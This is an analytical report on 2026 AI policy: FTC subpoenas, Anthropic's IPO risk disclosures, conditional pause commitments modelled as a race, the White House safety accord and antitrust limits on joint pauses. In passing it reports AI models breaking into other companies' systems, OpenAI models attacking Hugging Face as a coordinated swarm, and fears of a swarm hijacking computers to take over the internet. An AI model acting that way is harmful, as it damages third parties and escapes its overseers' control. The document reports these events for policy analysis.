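The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI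 safety probe*, 2026).

Models from both labs had recently broken into other companies' systems, which is enough to explain an investigation. Some of the administration's opponents also wanted one. Karpf cites Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, as saying the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable.

Caution may have increased Anthropic's legal exposure in one respect. The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers, and a lab that advertises its safety makes more promises it might break. The sensible response is to promise only what the lab can deliver, but a lab could also say less about safety.

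### Political risk in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The filing lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for employees. It does not name Trump, who had attacked Amodei in September and called him a "perfect little angel". Antitrust officials could also choose to examine Anthropic's large deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

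Anthropic's warning is weak evidence about the size of the penalty, because a prospectus lists possible risks without estimating their likelihood. It is better evidence that Anthropic expects a penalty and accepts it. The company said it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios' conclusion that the company had no plans to change its behavior.

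Officials seem to have reacted mostly to Anthropic's public statements and contract terms. Its decision to buy less compute than Amodei's forecast implied drew no comparable attack. A lab can therefore hedge against slow progress without much political risk. A lab that wants the whole industry to slow down takes more risk, because it has to argue for that in public.

### Critics who want more caution

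Anthropic also gets criticism from people who think it isn't cautious enough. One of its researchers quit, warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Mowshowitz objects that the company will not slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does. Chakravorti wants a second kind of prospectus covering the risks to the public.

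In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused labs at the frontier than without them, and calls this a "calculated bet".

The weak point of this argument is the word "regardless", because another strong competitor can make everyone move faster. In Gan's model of the race, a third lab more than quadruples the share of compute that each lab puts into capability research. A cautious third lab would have to make the others a great deal safer to offset that. Anthropic can point to some influence, since OpenAI has endorsed the call for a coordinated slowdown, and Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's essay. However, a lab gives up very little by endorsing a slowdown until somebody asks it to slow down.

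### Trust gained

Anthropic gained some unusual allies in its dispute with the Pentagon. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting it in the Washington appeal, and only one person filed in support of the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of them were defending limits on government power rather than Anthropic's views on AI.

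Consumers responded within days. Claude became the top free app in Apple's American app store the weekend after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day after OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Replacing the revenue from Anthropic's lost contract, at $100 million a year, would take about 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month. The number of people who downloaded Claude that weekend and later paid for it isn't public.

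There is less evidence that business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, cared about its stand. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI as the most valuable AI startup three months after the designation, but Anthropic's coding tools explain that at least as well as its stand does.

The public favors caution in general. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development. But answering a survey requires no sacrifice, and people who want the government to restrain AI companies don't necessarily trust a company that offers to restrain itself.

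## Agreements and conditional promises that lower the cost

Slowing down hurts a lab mostly because its rivals keep going. The lab can avoid much of that harm with a conditional commitment, a promise to slow down or stop if, and only if, its rivals verifiably do so too.

### What a conditional promise changes

In Gan's model of three evenly matched labs, if one lab alone falls a year behind, its chance of winning the commercial prize drops from 33% to 17%. If all three arrive a year later, each keeps its 33% chance and loses only about 3% from getting its money later. With a conditional promise, a lab offers to delay only if the others do, so it doesn't risk delaying alone. If no other lab joins, the lab loses nothing, but no delay happens.

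Once other labs join, the danger is that one of them will cheat. The table uses Gan's odds to show what happens if one of the three labs secretly keeps going and gains a lead before the others find out.

| Lead gained by cheating | Cheat's chance of the prize | Each honest lab's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| 3 months | 39% | 31% |
| 6 months | 44% | 28% |
| 12 months | 55% | 22% |

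Inspectors who catch a cheat within three months keep each honest lab's loss below three percentage points.

Suppose three labs agree to a one-year delay without inspectors, and one of them never slows down. According to Gan, the best one-year delay by all three would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. With one lab cheating, it would be about 59%. The two honest labs lose nearly a fifth of what they could expect to earn if they survive, but they are still better off than in an all-out race because they are about 65% more likely to survive. The cheating lab earns about 7% more than it would by complying, so every lab has a reason to cheat.

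The honest labs gain from signing only because the model assumes a very dangerous race. If delay reduced the danger by the same proportion in a safer race, they would lose by signing whenever the chance of catastrophe at full speed was below about 44%. A chief executive who believes the 5–10% chance given in surveys of AI researchers would want very good inspectors before signing.

### From pausing alone to pausing together

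In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training of stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it judged itself to be ahead and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on.

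A lab gives up little by keeping a promise that applies only when it is ahead, because with a six-month lead it can spend three months on safety and still finish first. But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and the leading American labs are usually so close that it could often say it isn't.

In June, Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, proposed a pause that would include rivals. It expected Anthropic to slow down or stop temporarily if its closest competitors verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms and be able to check on one another. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

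Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call to slow down was genuine and that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Nobody can prove him wrong while the conditions remain unmet, because an insincere lab could make the same offer. A sincere lab can make its offer more believable by letting inspectors in before other labs do.

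OpenAI replied that governments would have to decide. A month later, employees of the leading labs signed the petition for an international framework that could slow development, and both companies endorsed it. By August, the two leading startups publicly supported a slowdown that neither would start alone. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, had already called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused.

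### What Anthropic does alone and what it asks of others

Amodei's September essay went further because over the summer he had become alarmed that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

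He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments seek a deal with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Such access has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

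At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law and listed steps Anthropic was already taking. Some details of those steps come from *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Evaluators inside every frontier lab |
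| AI that improves AI | Waits 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier for research on future models | A speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement |
| Pace of training | Has delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January | Pacing of the whole frontier |
| Releases and testing | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Risk assessments before training or internal use, plus testing and auditing |

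Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capability researchers, to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens in recent months.

The steps in the middle column are voluntary, and Anthropic can reverse most of them. The 14-day wait is an experiment, and it delays research only a little. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, going without it for 14 days loses about three days of progress. A six-month wait would be a substantial loss.

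The delay to pretraining costs more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident forced the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By Gan's odds, finishing six weeks late would lower Anthropic's chance of the prize by about two percentage points. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a lab six weeks behind would have a model limited to tasks about a fifth shorter. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

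This is unilateral restraint, though Anthropic had concluded in February that stopping alone helps nobody. Amodei reconciles the two positions by distinguishing a slowdown from a stop, and he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also expects rivals to copy good practices without any agreement. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

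Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not they mattered. His larger objection is that Anthropic's standards are far too low, so an industry that matched them would still be unsafe. The recruiting argument also works best for practices that cost little. A rival might hire an evaluator to win over a few engineers, but it would be unlikely to delay its next model by six weeks for them.

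Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the September call, according to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026). Their companies' behavior since then has been mixed. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", a real concession from a company that needs money. On the same day, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit such self-improvement. The proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, as Terry (2026) put it in *National Review*.

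### The White House accord

The labs did reach one agreement in 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that each company agreed to:

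- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord itself creates no legal duty and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

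Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the resemblance is only partial. An auditor may not need to know how fast the lab is moving to check that its safety controls work, whereas an evaluator with an employee's access could find out that a supposedly paused training run was still going.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on research, so a lab that signs still gains as much as before by finishing a month earlier. Better audits might make the race safer, but Gan calculates that the labs would give up some of the extra safety to go faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. But the labs would then raise the share of their compute used for research from 50% to 61%, which would bring the chance back up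 to 66%.

If the labs instead raised safety's share of their compute from 5% to 25%, Gan finds that they would also raise research's share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. With a common limit on research as well, it would fall to 4%. The 54% is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that labs would leave no compute for customers. This is possible only because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their payoffs. A real lab would have to stop speeding up much sooner. Gan's main point doesn't depend on that figure, since nothing in the accord makes speed less profitable.

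### Whether labs may lawfully agree to pause

The labs could try to agree to limit their speed themselves, but American antitrust law might make that illegal. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

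The legal risk of an agreement depends on how the labs arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other labs hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead considers several versions.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
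| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Easier to defend, but still uncertain | One lab's failed test still stops its competitors' work |
| The labs sign an agreement with each other | High | A court might condemn it without considering safety |
| A law requires labs to stop at a set level of danger | Little, because the labs are obeying the law | Congress has to pass it |

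The terms that make a pause credible, such as written commitments, a duty to notify the other labs, inspections and penalties for leaving, also help a prosecutor prove that the competitors had an agreement.

Even a court that agrees to weigh an agreement's benefits may not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, particularly since most of the possible victims are not customers of any lab. But a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the proven loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient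 federal policy.

Even a public conditional promise may carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had offered on a call with stock analysts to end a price war with its only major competitor. The agency treated this as an invitation to collude, although the competitor had not accepted. An offer to slow down for safety, addressed to governments as well as competitors, is easier to defend. Still, a lab that named the exact date and terms on which it wanted its rivals to stop would run a greater risk than one that asked Congress to act.

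American antitrust law is more lenient toward some joint research and standard-setting. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying projects. Shared safety tests might qualify, but an agreement to do less research is a poor fit for a law meant to help companies do research together. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

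The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several commenters asked the agencies to protect safety work. New guidance could reassure labs about federal prosecutors, but it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

### China, cheating and who gains

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that China would not pause, and Amodei wrote in January that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. Both may be right, but American labs could still slow down somewhat for a while without losing their lead. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese labs are eight months behind and advance at full speed. They would catch up after 32 months if American labs slowed to three-quarters of full speed, and after 16 months if American labs slowed to half speed.

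Amodei hopes to gain more time by restricting China's access to chips, and supports three bills for that purpose. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Chinese labs would catch up more slowly if they depend on copying American models. They would catch up sooner if American labs published more or let somebody steal a model's weights, the numbers that define it. Anthropic delayed its pretraining partly to protect its weights.

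A deal that includes China would need much better verification. The Anthropic Institute pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The main one, the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, let inspectors visit bases and count missiles as the two sides destroyed them. A data center is easy to find because of the power it uses, but an inspector outside the building can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a stronger model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic understated the barriers to controlling the technology.

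Evaluators inside the labs could check some promises well. For example, a 14-day wait should be visible in the records of which models researchers used. Improvements in research methods are harder to monitor, since a lab that paused its large training runs could still use small experiments to prepare for a faster restart. China has not agreed to anything like this. In September the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but far from inspection.

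Critics also suspect that the leading labs want to freeze the race while they are ahead. An exemption for small companies, like the one in California's SB 53, protects startups but not a lab that is only slightly behind the leaders.

By the earlier odds, a lab with a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 44% chance of the prize, and each rival has 28%. If a rule delays all three by a year, those chances stay the same, so each lab gives up little, though a rival that had expected to overtake would be disappointed. If labs must instead stop at a fixed level of capability, the leader waits there while the others catch up, and its chance falls to 33%. The Anthropic Institute has warned that letting the least cautious labs catch up could leave everyone less safe. That might be true, but a leader would also have selfish reasons to say it. Anthropic would be more convincing if it accepted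 a rule that reduced its own lead.

Gan's model includes a more radical way to avoid freezing the labs' current ranking. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing. They would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they published would also reach China. Publishing everything would give competitors the research that the leading American labs' businesses depend on, so those labs would probably resist it even more than a speed limit.

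### Contract, law or treaty

A contract, a law and a treaty would each remove different obstacles.

| Obstacle | Contract between labs | American law | Treaty with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rivals keep going | Stops only those that sign | Can stop all of them | Needs a law to bind private labs |
| Chinese labs keep going | Not unless they sign too | Can slow them through chip controls | Can stop them if China complies |
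| Labs cheat | Can provide inspectors and penalties | Can add fines and legal powers to inspect | Needs inspectors whom both countries admit |
| Antitrust | Makes the problem worse | Can remove it | Needs a law to remove it |
| Leaders freeze the order | Leaders would probably write the terms | Congress can set the terms, though labs will lobby | Could favor whichever country is ahead |

A contract between labs would be the fastest option, and it would suit details that legislators handle badly, such as which tests trigger a pause. But courts don't enforce illegal agreements, so a lab that broke the contract might escape the penalties if a court found it illegal. A contract is most useful for a narrower purpose, such as giving an evaluator the right to enter one lab and report what it finds.

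A law would best address the problem among American labs because it can bind a company that refuses to sign anything, and labs that obey it are not colluding. Congress could also take the smaller step of letting labs agree on safety pauses under government supervision. Felstead wants any such antitrust exemption to be narrow, so that labs can't use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of the essay, strongly agrees with both. These positions make the charge of regulatory capture a little less plausible, because a company that had captured its regulator would probably ask for protection from the states and from lawsuits.

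The next Congress may be more willing to pass such a law. Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions as power shifts in Washington, and Chen reports that twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties have urged Congress to legislate on AI safety. But Trump could veto a bill, and Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

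Only a treaty, or something close to one, could make Chinese labs slow down too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took six years from the start of formal talks to the signing, and the United States withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Amodei gave governments 6–12 months in his warning about the swarm.
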